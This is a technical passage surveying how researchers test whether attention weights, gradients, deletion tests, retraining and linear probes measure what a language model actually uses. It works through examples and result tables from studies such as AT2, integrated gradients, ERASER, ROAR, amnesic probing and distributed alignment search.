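*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies why language models sometimes use a word after being told not to. Where the pull towards the forbidden word was strongest, the average attention on that word in the instruction was practically the same when the model failed (0.011) as when it obeyed (0.012). The attention on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. The paper describes attention weights as a signal of where information moves, not of whether the model uses it.

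Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, take this as a reason to learn which heads to trust. Their method, AT2, treats each head's attention weight as evidence about a word's effect, and uses ablations to find out how good the evidence is. The score of a source $s$, which can be a word or a sentence, is

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s)$$

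Here $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the source, averaged over the tokens of the response. The coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ determines how much that head counts.

Suppose a model has two heads and answers "21 yards" to a question about a football match. The first head gives the number "21" in the match report a weight of 0.30 and the team's name 0.02. The second gives the number 0.02 and the team's name 0.60. Averaging the two heads ranks the team's name first, 0.31 to 0.16. If ablations show that the first head should have a coefficient of 2 and the second 0.1, the weighted sum ranks the number first, 0.60 to 0.10.

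To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues run 32 ablations on each of 2,000 examples. In each ablation, they hide each source from the model with a probability of one half and record how likely the model is to give the same response. They use the sum of the remaining sources' scores as a prediction, and adjust the coefficients until the predictions correlate as well as possible with the recorded likelihoods. This takes about 64,000 runs of the language model but is done only once, and scoring a new response afterwards needs no ablations.

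They tested AT2 on two language models answering questions or summarising articles, and on a third that writes out its reasoning before answering. One measure was how far the log-probability of the response fell after removing the five highest-scoring sources. The other was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random ablations:

$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\big(\text{predicted effects},\ \text{actual effects}\big)$$

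AT2 consistently beat average attention and gradients on both. It performed about as well as a method that runs many new ablations for every response. Its advantage over average attention was particularly clear for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, where average attention was a poor guide. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself, so they seem to capture something fairly stable about the heads.

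The method also computes its scores in less than half the time it takes to run the model once, while the ablation methods it matches need at least 32 runs. In a practical test, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the scores to remove less important passages before the model answered a question again. This improved the answers more than using average attention or 32 new ablations to choose which passages to remove.

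This result is the best reply so far to the pessimistic reading of the 2019 experiments. At least in these models, attention weights contain enough information to predict the effects of removing text. But the result doesn't justify calling a single weight "importance", because a weight of 0.3 can correspond to a large effect in one head and almost none in another, and the coefficients that distinguish these heads come from ablations.

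AT2 also cannot represent redundancy between sentences, because it adds up separate scores. If two sentences state the same fact, removing either one may not change the answer, while removing both does. AT2 gives each sentence part of the credit. A large coefficient also does not prove that a head carries the information, because its attention may only correlate with that of another head that does. Testing this requires ablating the head.

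## Which measure of importance a weight should be checked against

To say that a weight measures importance wrongly, a researcher needs a better measure to compare it with. Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting words. The EEG study compared gates with the effect of retraining a network without one of its inputs. These measures can differ from one another as much as they differ from the weights, because each describes the effect of a different change.

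### Gradients and what they miss

In a linear model, an input's contribution is its coefficient multiplied by its value. A neural network has no fixed coefficients, but its gradient at a given input plays a similar role. This leads to a simple attribution method, gradient times input:

$$A_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The method fails where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

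$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - x)$$

Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0. But $x$ matters, because setting it to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. A classifier that is almost certain of its answer can behave the same way. Slightly stronger praise in a film review would not raise its confidence, but removing the praise might remove the basis for its answer.

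Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, called integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the real one:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. The attributions always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

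The result depends on the baseline. If the line starts at 1 instead of 0, the attribution in the same example is 0, because the output is the same at both ends. Text has no obvious blank input to use as a baseline. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of university course notes on attribution, lists vectors of zeros, padding tokens, mask tokens and average word vectors as possible baselines, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically.

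Completeness also does not determine how to divide the total among the inputs. Suppose a function counts complete pairs of shoes, $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, and there are one left shoe and three right shoes. The output is 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the left shoe, since only more left shoes would make more pairs. The Shapley value, which averages an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added, divides the credit equally. In a deletion test, removing either kind of shoe lowers the output by 1.

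| Measure | Left shoe | Right shoes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Effect of removal | 1 | 1 |

Equal hand-assigned weights for the two inputs would match two of these measures but not the third. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the first two methods on the same function and admit that preferring either result seems "somewhat subjective".

Among methods that follow a single path from the baseline to the input, integrated gradients is provably the only one that always gives interchangeable inputs with equal values the same credit. If a method may average over several paths, the Shapley value meets all the same conditions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes a similar point about later proofs, which fix the class of methods and the path in advance. A designer therefore can't use these proofs to decide which of the rows above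 a weight should match.

### Deleting the highest-scoring words

A more direct approach is to delete the words that a score ranks highest and see what happens. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven language tasks, defined two measures of this kind. If $m(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to its original answer for text $x$, and $r$ is the set of words that the score selects, then

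$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the loss of confidence after deleting the selected words, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the loss after deleting everything else, so a low value is good.

The same selection of words can do well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. Suppose a review contains the words "excellent" and "superb", and the model is 90% confident if it sees either word but only 50% confident if it sees neither. Selecting only "excellent" gives a sufficiency of 0, which is perfect, because that word alone keeps the model 90% confident. It also gives a comprehensiveness of 0, which is as bad as selecting a word the model ignores, because the model still sees "superb" when "excellent" is removed.

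Attention and gradients score every word instead of selecting a few, so DeYoung and colleagues took the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and averaged the results. They also tested LIME, which repeatedly changes the input, for example by masking random words, and fits a simple formula to the model's outputs. The table shows three of the tasks: judging film reviews, checking claims against a text (FEVER), and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI).

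| Score | Reviews: compr. | Reviews: suff. | FEVER: compr. | FEVER: suff. | e-SNLI: compr. | e-SNLI: suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

Attention did much better than random scores on film reviews but hardly better on FEVER. On reviews, gradients did better than attention on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency, so even these two closely related measures rank the methods differently. LIME did best throughout, but this is less impressive than it looks because LIME derives its scores from what happens when words are removed, and the benchmark measures nearly the same thing.

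Short inputs are another problem for sufficiency scores. Examples in e-SNLI average 16 tokens, so keeping the top 10% leaves the model with one or two. Its confidence on such a fragment may have little to do with how it processes a full sentence.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

Sundararajan and colleagues had raised this objection to deletion tests on images, where a score may drop simply because the network has never seen anything like the altered picture. They turned to axioms because they could not find an empirical test that separated this effect from a fault in the attribution method or in the model.

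Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the effect can be. Their network classified ImageNet photographs with 76.68% accuracy, which fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs had therefore survived, but the original network could not use it in that form.

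ROAR ("remove and retrain"), the method Hooker and colleagues developed, replaces the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest, in both the training and test images, and trains new networks from scratch on the altered images. If the attribution method has found the informative pixels, these networks should be much less accurate than networks trained on images with random pixels replaced. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 attribution methods on three image datasets, training five networks for each method and share of pixels replaced.

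Plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than random rankings. Two methods that combine 15 noisy estimates did far better, one by averaging their squares and the other by taking their variance. Integrated gradients satisfies attractive axioms but fails this demanding test. The failure may not count strongly against it, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are often nearly the same. Even if a method correctly finds the pixels that the original network relied on, a new network could recover the same information from the pixels next to them.

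Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network differs from the original and that redundant inputs can hide the effect of removing one of them. To limit the second problem, they remove pixels in several stages, expecting accuracy to drop sharply once a whole set of redundant pixels is gone. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) notes that researchers have widely adopted ROAR, but the choice of metric remains contentious.

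### Removal with and without retraining

The difference between the two tests is easy to calculate when inputs are redundant. Suppose two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are identical, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correct output is $y = x_1 + x_2$. Since $y$ is twice either input, its variance is 4. A trained model computes $\hat{y} = x_1 + x_2$ and makes no errors.

If a researcher replaces $x_2$ with its mean without retraining the model, the prediction becomes $x_1$. The error is then $x_2$, whose variance of 1 is a quarter of the variance of $y$, so this test gives $x_2$ an importance of 0.25. If the researcher instead retrains the model without $x_2$, it learns $\hat{y} = 2x_1$ and again makes no errors, so $x_2$ gets an importance of 0.

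The same calculation works for inputs that are only partly redundant. If their correlation is $\rho$, the share of variance lost is

$$\text{without retraining: } \frac{1}{2(1+\rho)}, \qquad \text{with retraining: } \frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

Both formulas give 0.5 for independent inputs, but they give 0.26 and 0.05 when the inputs have a correlation of 0.9. The tests therefore disagree more as inputs become more correlated, and words in a text are nearly always correlated.

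Retraining also can't distinguish between models that use the copies differently. A model that computes $1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ is just as accurate as one that computes $x_1 + x_2$. A designer could produce the first model by fixing weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and letting training choose one shared multiplier. Without retraining, removing $x_1$ adds error equal to 56% of the variance and removing $x_2$ adds 6%, which confirms the designer's ranking. With retraining, removing either one adds no error.

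If "importance" means what a finished model uses, the test should leave that model's parameters unchanged. If it means which inputs are worth collecting for a future model, retraining is the better test. A hospital that confuses the two might keep paying for a measurement that duplicates another, or stop taking a duplicate measurement that its current model depends on.

Hooker and colleagues' artificial data show that a trained model can depend on features that a retrained model doesn't need. They generated 16 features that shared a common source of noise, but only four contained information about the answer. When they removed the 12 uninformative features from a trained linear model, accuracy fell quickly, but it did not fall at all when they retrained the model without those features. They conclude that the test without retraining rewards a completely wrong ranking. However, the trained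 model did depend on the 12 features, because the least-squares solution for such data generally uses them to subtract the shared noise from the other four.

### Retraining as a gold standard for gates

Deshmukh and colleagues, whose gates ranked EEG statistics almost backwards, call retraining-based ablation the "gold standard" and a causal measure by construction. It is causal, but it measures the effect in a new network. This suits one of their aims, finding which statistics help infer a simulation's settings. It is only indirect evidence of what a gated network relies on.

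A large drop in accuracy after retraining without a statistic is still good evidence that the original network used it. A gated network that ignored total signal power should have done about as badly as one retrained without it, but adding sigmoid gates did not reduce accuracy. Those networks must have been using total signal power despite its low gate score, so the objection does not undermine the study's main example.

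The other six drops are weaker evidence, because overlapping statistics can replace one another. Deshmukh and colleagues report that the correlation between gates and ablation was still −0.41 after they left total signal power out of the comparison, but that figure depends entirely on the order of those six fairly small drops.

A further limitation is that at least one of the two gates was checked against a benchmark from networks that did not contain it. The 90 training runs consist of three kinds of network and seven ablations, each with nine seeds, so each ablation was run in only one kind of network.

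*Backbone-Conditional Behavior of Modality Gating in Multi-Modal Prostate MRI Segmentation* (2026) tests a trained network's gates, which weight different types of prostate scan. It replaces each patient's gate values with the average from the training data, without retraining, and measures the change in performance. This isolates the benefit of adjusting the gate to each patient, but it could miss even a large effect from a gate that never varies, because the average would equal the original value.

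### Training a model to expect gaps

Andreas Madsen and colleagues have worked on both weaknesses, hidden redundancy and unfamiliar input. One of their methods keeps the retraining but recalculates the importance scores after each round of masking. If two inputs are identical, the first round masks one copy and the retrained model relies wholly on the other, which therefore gets a high score in the second round.

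Another method trains a language model on text with randomly masked words. The masked inputs used in testing then resemble its training data, and researchers can test the same model that people will use by deleting words from its input. This seems the most practical answer to the objection about unfamiliar inputs, at least for developers who control the training.

Training with masked inputs changes what a deletion test measures, though. A model that often sees one of two copies masked will learn to double the other, so removing a copy doesn't worsen its predictions, as with retraining. That result is correct for the mask-trained model, but an ordinary model given the same inputs could still lose a quarter of the variance. A deletion test on a mask-trained model therefore can't settle a dispute about an attention weight in a model trained without masking.

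### Scrambling the model

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a more basic check on attribution. If a map of important pixels describes what a network has learned, it should change when someone replaces the learned parameters with random ones. It should also differ between a network trained on correct labels and one trained on random labels.

According to Bau Lab's summary, plain gradients and integrated gradients passed. Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, produced similar-looking maps for trained and random networks. Guided Grad-CAM mostly traced the edges of objects, whatever the network had learned. People could easily have mistaken such maps for good explanations, since looking at a bird's edges is a sensible way to recognise it.

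Results from these checks do not always carry over to other data. Deshmukh and colleagues cite research on EEG networks in which gradients failed a similar check but DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a reference input, passed. In 2021 Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued that the choice of tasks could produce some of the original checks' results.

That could happen with gradient times input. For an input of (3, 0, 0), the method gives the second and third entries a score of 0 whatever the gradients are. If the first gradient is nonzero in both the trained and the scrambled network, the first entry gets all the credit in both. The maps look alike because of the input, and the trained network's map may still be correct.

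Passing the check also proves little, because it can only detect scores that contain no information about the trained model. Plain gradients pass on images, yet they give an important input a score of 0 wherever the function is flat.

Hand-set weights do not depend on a model's learned parameters. If someone scrambles every learned parameter in a model with ALiBi, the fixed penalty on distance stays the same, whether or not training had offset its effect.

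### Recent tests on language models

Much of this work concerns images or classifiers. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, tested eight attribution methods on models that translate into English. Their idea is that a good attribution should help another model to do the same job. They took a trained translation model, the teacher, and computed a map $E'$ of how much each source word mattered to each word of the translation. They then trained a new model, the student, on 220,000 sentence pairs and built the maps into its attention. The most effective way was to multiply the attention scores by the map before the softmax:

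$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}} \odot E'\right) V$$

The table gives the students' BLEU scores for German with two teachers. Value zeroing, in the last row, sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how much the vectors at other positions change.

| Map given to the student | Teacher: Marian-MT | Teacher: mBART |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 26.1 |
| GradientSHAP | 29.1 | 24.9 |
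| Gradient times input | 33.7 | 28.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 28.8 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 39.0 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 51.4 |

Random maps lowered the score from 25.8 to 23.0, so the gains depend on meaningful information in the map. But they are too large to come only from a better understanding of the teacher. Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed the maps from the correct translation and gave them to the student during testing as well, in order to compare the methods under ideal conditions. A map can therefore help by revealing something about the answer, whether or not it shows what the teacher relied on.

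A repeat of the experiment used the teacher's own translations as the target, which comes closer to testing faithfulness. Attention maps raised the German score from 54.6 to 75.4, and integrated gradients raised it to 67.3. The maps still came from the output the student had to predict.

A further experiment suggests why attention did so well. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained a separate transformer to reproduce each kind of map. The more often this transformer found the same top three source words as the map, the more that kind of map helped the student, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.97. Attention maps were the easiest to reproduce, as expected, since transformers themselves use attention. The test may therefore favour maps in a form that attention can use and give low scores to faithful maps in other forms. A useful control would be to give the student word alignments made by people,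 which contain no information about the teacher. If those helped as much as attention maps, the test would not be measuring faithfulness.

Attention usually does worse than gradients in the deletion tests of DeYoung and colleagues, but clearly better here. A developer who wanted to defend or attack an attention weight could therefore find a published standard that gives the desired result.

Measures of importance can themselves be tested on cases where the right answer is known. Serrano (2024) did this with grammar in *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*. In "The key to the cabinets is", the word "key" determines that the verb is singular, and "cabinets" is a distraction. Serrano ranked the words before the verb by their importance scores and recorded what share of them a reader would have to check before reaching one that determines the verb's form, so a lower share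 is better. The first set of sentences came from a standard grammar test and was often nonsensical, while the second consisted of sentences generated by the models.

| Model | Test sentences | Size of gradient | Gradient times input | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Nonsensical | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2 | Model-written | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Mistral | Nonsensical | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
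| Mistral | Model-written | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| OLMo | Nonsensical | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| OLMo | Model-written | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

Serrano concludes that the unusual sentences led to the same choice of method as the natural ones. They did, but for Llama 2 the gap between the two methods shrank from 0.19 to 0.01, and the unusual sentences made one method look far worse than it was on natural ones.

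The test also assumes that the model follows the grammar. If a model goes by the nearest noun instead, a faithful score will point to "cabinets" and the test will count this as a mistake. This may partly explain why neither method clearly beat a random order on OLMo, though Serrano suggests that gradients are a poor approximation of how that model works. Either way, a gradient that is a reasonable standard for a weight in Mistral may be useless for the same kind of weight in OLMo.

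## Whether information that can be decoded is used

Gradients and deletion tests measure how a model's output responds to a change, while probes measure what information the model's activations contain. Suppose a model drafts replies to customers, and its designer gives each message an importance weight based on its topic. If a researcher can decode that weight from the activations in a late layer, this doesn't show that the rest of the model uses it, because the information may be left over from an earlier step.

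### Fitting a linear probe

To fit a probe, a researcher runs the model on many inputs and records the activation $a_j$ at one layer for each of them, together with the true value $f_j$ of the property, here the importance weight. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a number and adds up the results. Fitting it means choosing the numbers $w$ and a constant $b$ that make the squared error as small as possible:

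$$\sum_j (w \cdot a_j + b - f_j)^2$$

Statisticians call this ordinary least squares. If the property is a category, such as noun or verb, the probe computes one score per category and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. Fitting the probe does not change the model.

Like any correlation, this requires a property that varies, so a probe can't reveal anything about a weight that never changes.

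A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of a model's activations, so if it can accurately tell whether a statement is true, the model seems to have already done the difficult computation. The weights $w$ also define a direction in the space of activations. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) notes that researchers have found readable directions for factual knowledge, refusal and the language of a text. But a probe's accuracy alone does not show that its direction represents truth, or that moving an activation along it will change the model's answer. Barez and colleagues caution that a probe may be detecting something that is merely correlated with the property, such as how common a word is instead of its part of speech.

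### Random labels as a control

A probe may also have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this on ELMo, a language model built from BiLSTMs. Their probes assigned each word one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. These tags follow no linguistic rule, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

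| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the large nonlinear one is nearly as accurate at learning random labels, so its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. The control also affects comparisons between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but their selectivity was lower on the first (26.0) than on the second (31.4). The first layer may have scored higher only because it makes individual words easier to identify.

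The random-tag control is also hard to interpret, because a random tag depends only on the word, and activations contain information about the word. A high score on random tags may therefore come from the activations as well as from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probe reached 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that a property is easy to read from the activations.

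### Removing what the probe finds

If a model uses parts of speech to predict words, its predictions should get worse when that information is gone. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a test. They fitted a linear classifier to BERT's activations and removed the direction it relied on. With $w$ scaled to length 1, this means

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

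They then fitted a new classifier to what remained, removed its direction too, and continued until no linear classifier could do better than always guessing the most common category. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. Before they removed any directions, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common category) | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | After random removal |
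|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Starts of phrases | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Ends of phrases | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

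The probes found the starts and ends of phrases quite reliably, but BERT predicted words just as well after this information was removed. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property affected word prediction. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but the phrase-boundary result shows that a property can be decoded even when it is irrelevant to the task.

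In this experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing information at random lowered it to 57.3%. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly when the task is harder.

The first row of the table has a different problem, which is that removing 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations leaves hardly anything, whichever directions they are. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties and found that random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of them. Under Elazar and colleagues' rule, those two results would not be evidence that BERT uses the properties.

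Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then tried two methods that remove fewer directions than INLP. Mean projection removes one direction per category, the difference between that category's average activation and the average of all the others. LEACE is proven to remove everything a linear probe could read. For grammatical relations, each method removed 41 directions, compared with 779 for INLP in the repeated experiment.

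| Method | Relations: targeted | Relations: random | 45 parts of speech: targeted | 45 parts of speech: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% | 4.7% | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 94.0% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 93.7% | 71.0% | 94.0% |

BERT seems to use grammatical relations, but removing them lowers performance by about 7 or 15 percentage points rather than 87. The estimates from the two gentler methods differ by a factor of two, so the experiment is better evidence that the information matters than of how much it matters.

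### Complete and selective removal

Any such intervention should be complete, leaving no trace of the property's old value, and selective, leaving other properties unchanged. (Hewitt and Liang use "selective" in a different sense.) Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both with probes that took no part in the intervention.

Their test sentences were like "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb has to agree with "boy". The intervention targets the number of the subject, singular or plural, and should not affect the number of the nearby noun "keys". Let $P_{\text{after}}$ be the probabilities that a separate probe gives for the subject's number after the intervention, and $P_{\text{goal}}$ the probabilities it should give. Let $Q_{\text{before}}$ and $Q_{\text{after}}$ be the probabilities for the nearby noun. Then

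$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \frac{\delta(P_{\text{after}}, P_{\text{goal}})}{\delta_{\max}}, \qquad \text{selectivity} = 1 - \frac{\delta(Q_{\text{after}}, Q_{\text{before}})}{\delta'_{\max}}$$

Here $\delta$ is the total variation distance, and each denominator is the largest distance possible, so both scores run from 0 to 1.

In BERT's last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity, while AlterRep scored 1.00 and 0.72. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes the activation to the other side of their boundary, so that a singular subject looks plural. Canby and colleagues suggest that replacing a value works better than removing it because the result resembles an activation that real text could produce. "The boys with the keys" is an ordinary phrase, but no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. This explanation also casts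 some doubt on INLP's low completeness score, since the separate probes were not trained on activations without a number and may have misclassified them.

Newer work applies the same scores to larger models. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports perfect completeness for its own method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But a probe also produces this score, so the score shows that the probe now classifies the representation as plural. Only the model's choice of verb can show whether the model also treats the subject as plural.

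As a shortcut, many researchers remove only the direction that their probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) explains how this can fail, using an activation with two entries, $h = (y, y)$, which stores the same value twice. A probe that reads the first entry works perfectly. Deleting that entry gives $(0, y)$, which still contains the value, and a new probe can read it from the second entry just as well. The model's output gets worse if the model uses the first entry and doesn't change if it uses the second.

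Jiang found this redundancy in trained networks. One was Mamba, a sequence model without attention, trained to track whether the number of ones in a string is odd or even. A probe was 98.7% accurate before its direction was removed and 98.8% accurate after it was refitted. On this task and another that requires tracking a running permutation, five kinds of network lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy above chance when one direction was removed. When INLP removed directions until no probe worked, or until 100 were gone, the loss was 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of network and task. Removing the same number of random directions caused a loss of at most 3.9%. The networks therefore depended heavily on information that removing a single direction would have suggested they ignored.

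The remaining combination, Mamba on odd and even, gave mixed results. In one training run, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to chance, but the network still solved the task. The information may have survived in a form that no linear probe can detect.

### Finding a direction by intervention

All these methods start with a direction from which a property can be decoded well, then test whether the model uses that direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead searches for the direction that has the intended effect on the output.

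Suppose a language model has to complete "was born in 19" after a person's name. A researcher takes one person born in the 1920s, the base, and another born in the 1980s, the source. For a candidate direction $v$ of length 1, the researcher replaces the base activation's component along $v$ with the source's:

$$\tilde{a} = a_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot a_{\text{source}} - v \cdot a_{\text{base}})\,v$$

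If $v$ is the direction the model uses for birth years, the next digit should change from 2 to 8. DAS starts with a random $v$, measures how far the model's answer is from the source's decade, and adjusts $v$ by gradient descent over many pairs of people. The model's parameters stay fixed.

If a variable needs more than one direction, DAS learns a rotation $Q$ of the whole space, as *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) explains. It computes $z = Qh$ for both inputs, swaps a few entries of $z$ and rotates the result back. The researcher then scores the rotation on pairs that were not used to learn it. Researchers originally had to search by hand for the number of entries to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version of the method that learns this number, and applied that version to the language model Alpaca.

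The first results also showed that a direction can be correctly identified but given too broad a name. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) found perfect matches for two variables: whether two items are equal and whether one word's meaning entails another's. The equality variable did not break down into simpler parts, but the entailment variable turned out to consist of smaller parts that encoded which words were present.

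DAS is a useful reference for judging probes because it does not involve decoding. But it searches for an effect, so finding one is not surprising, and a swap can work through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

### Why an accurate probe can point the wrong way

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that the usual way of fitting a probe favours directions the model does not use. Their derivation describes activations by their principal directions. These are perpendicular to one another, and the activations' coordinates along them are uncorrelated. Let $z_j$ be the coordinate of activation $j$ along one of them, and shift $z$ and the property $f$ so that both have a mean of 0. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated, the squared error splits into a separate problem for each direction. The probe's weight $w$ on this direction minimises

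$$\sum_j (w z_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w^2$$

The last term is an optional penalty on large weights, and a probe with this penalty is called a ridge probe. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sum_j z_j(w z_j - f_j) + \lambda w = 0$. Dividing this by the number of examples, $n$, turns the sums into a covariance and a variance, and solving for $w$ gives

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(z, f)}{\sigma_z^2 + \lambda/n}$$

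Without a penalty, the weight is the covariance with the property divided by the variance along the direction. In a finite sample, even a direction that has nothing to do with the property will have a small covariance with it by chance, typically about $\sigma_z \sigma_f/\sqrt{n}$. Dividing this by $\sigma_z^2$ gives a typical weight of

$$|w| \approx \frac{\sigma_f}{\sigma_z \sqrt{n}}$$

The less the activations vary along an irrelevant direction, the more weight the probe puts on it.

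For example, suppose there are 8,000 examples, the property has a standard deviation of 1, and there are only two directions. The model uses the first direction, which has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with the property, so the probe's weight on it is 0.5. The second direction is irrelevant and has a standard deviation of 0.001, so the probe's weight on it is typically about 11.2. The probe's direction is then almost the same as the irrelevant one. This barely affects the probe's predictions, because the irrelevant direction adds noise of only 11.2 × 0.001, or about 0.011. But if a researcher swaps the component along the probe's direction between two inputs, as in DAS, the swap transfers only about 0.2% of their difference along the useful direction.

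A penalty of $\lambda = 80$ adds 0.01 to both variances. The useful weight falls only from 0.5 to 0.495, while the irrelevant weight falls from 11.2 to 0.001. The swap now transfers nearly the whole difference.

### The result in two networks

Emneby and colleagues tested whether decodable information is used in a small transformer and in Llama-2-7B. The small transformer predicts symbols from a process that moves between three hidden states. To predict well, it has to track the probability of each state, and the correct output for any set of probabilities is known exactly. The probes decode these probabilities from the transformer's last layer. The researchers then moved the activations along the probes' directions and compared the transformer's output with the correct output.

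In Llama, the probes decoded people's birth years from 8,000 prompts. The researchers swapped components between people and measured the squared error, in decades, between the model's answer and the source person's true birth decade. For each network, they fitted ridge probes with a range of penalties and kept the probe with the lowest error after intervention.

| Network | Direction | Error in decoding | Error after intervention | Angle to DAS |
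|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Probe without penalty | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Probe without penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

In both networks, the probe that decodes best is nearly perpendicular to the direction that DAS found, and moving along the probe's direction has almost no effect. In Llama, doing so leaves the error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The variance along the unpenalised directions is tiny, as the theory predicts. In the small transformer, a single direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ accounts for 91.5% of the probe's squared weight.

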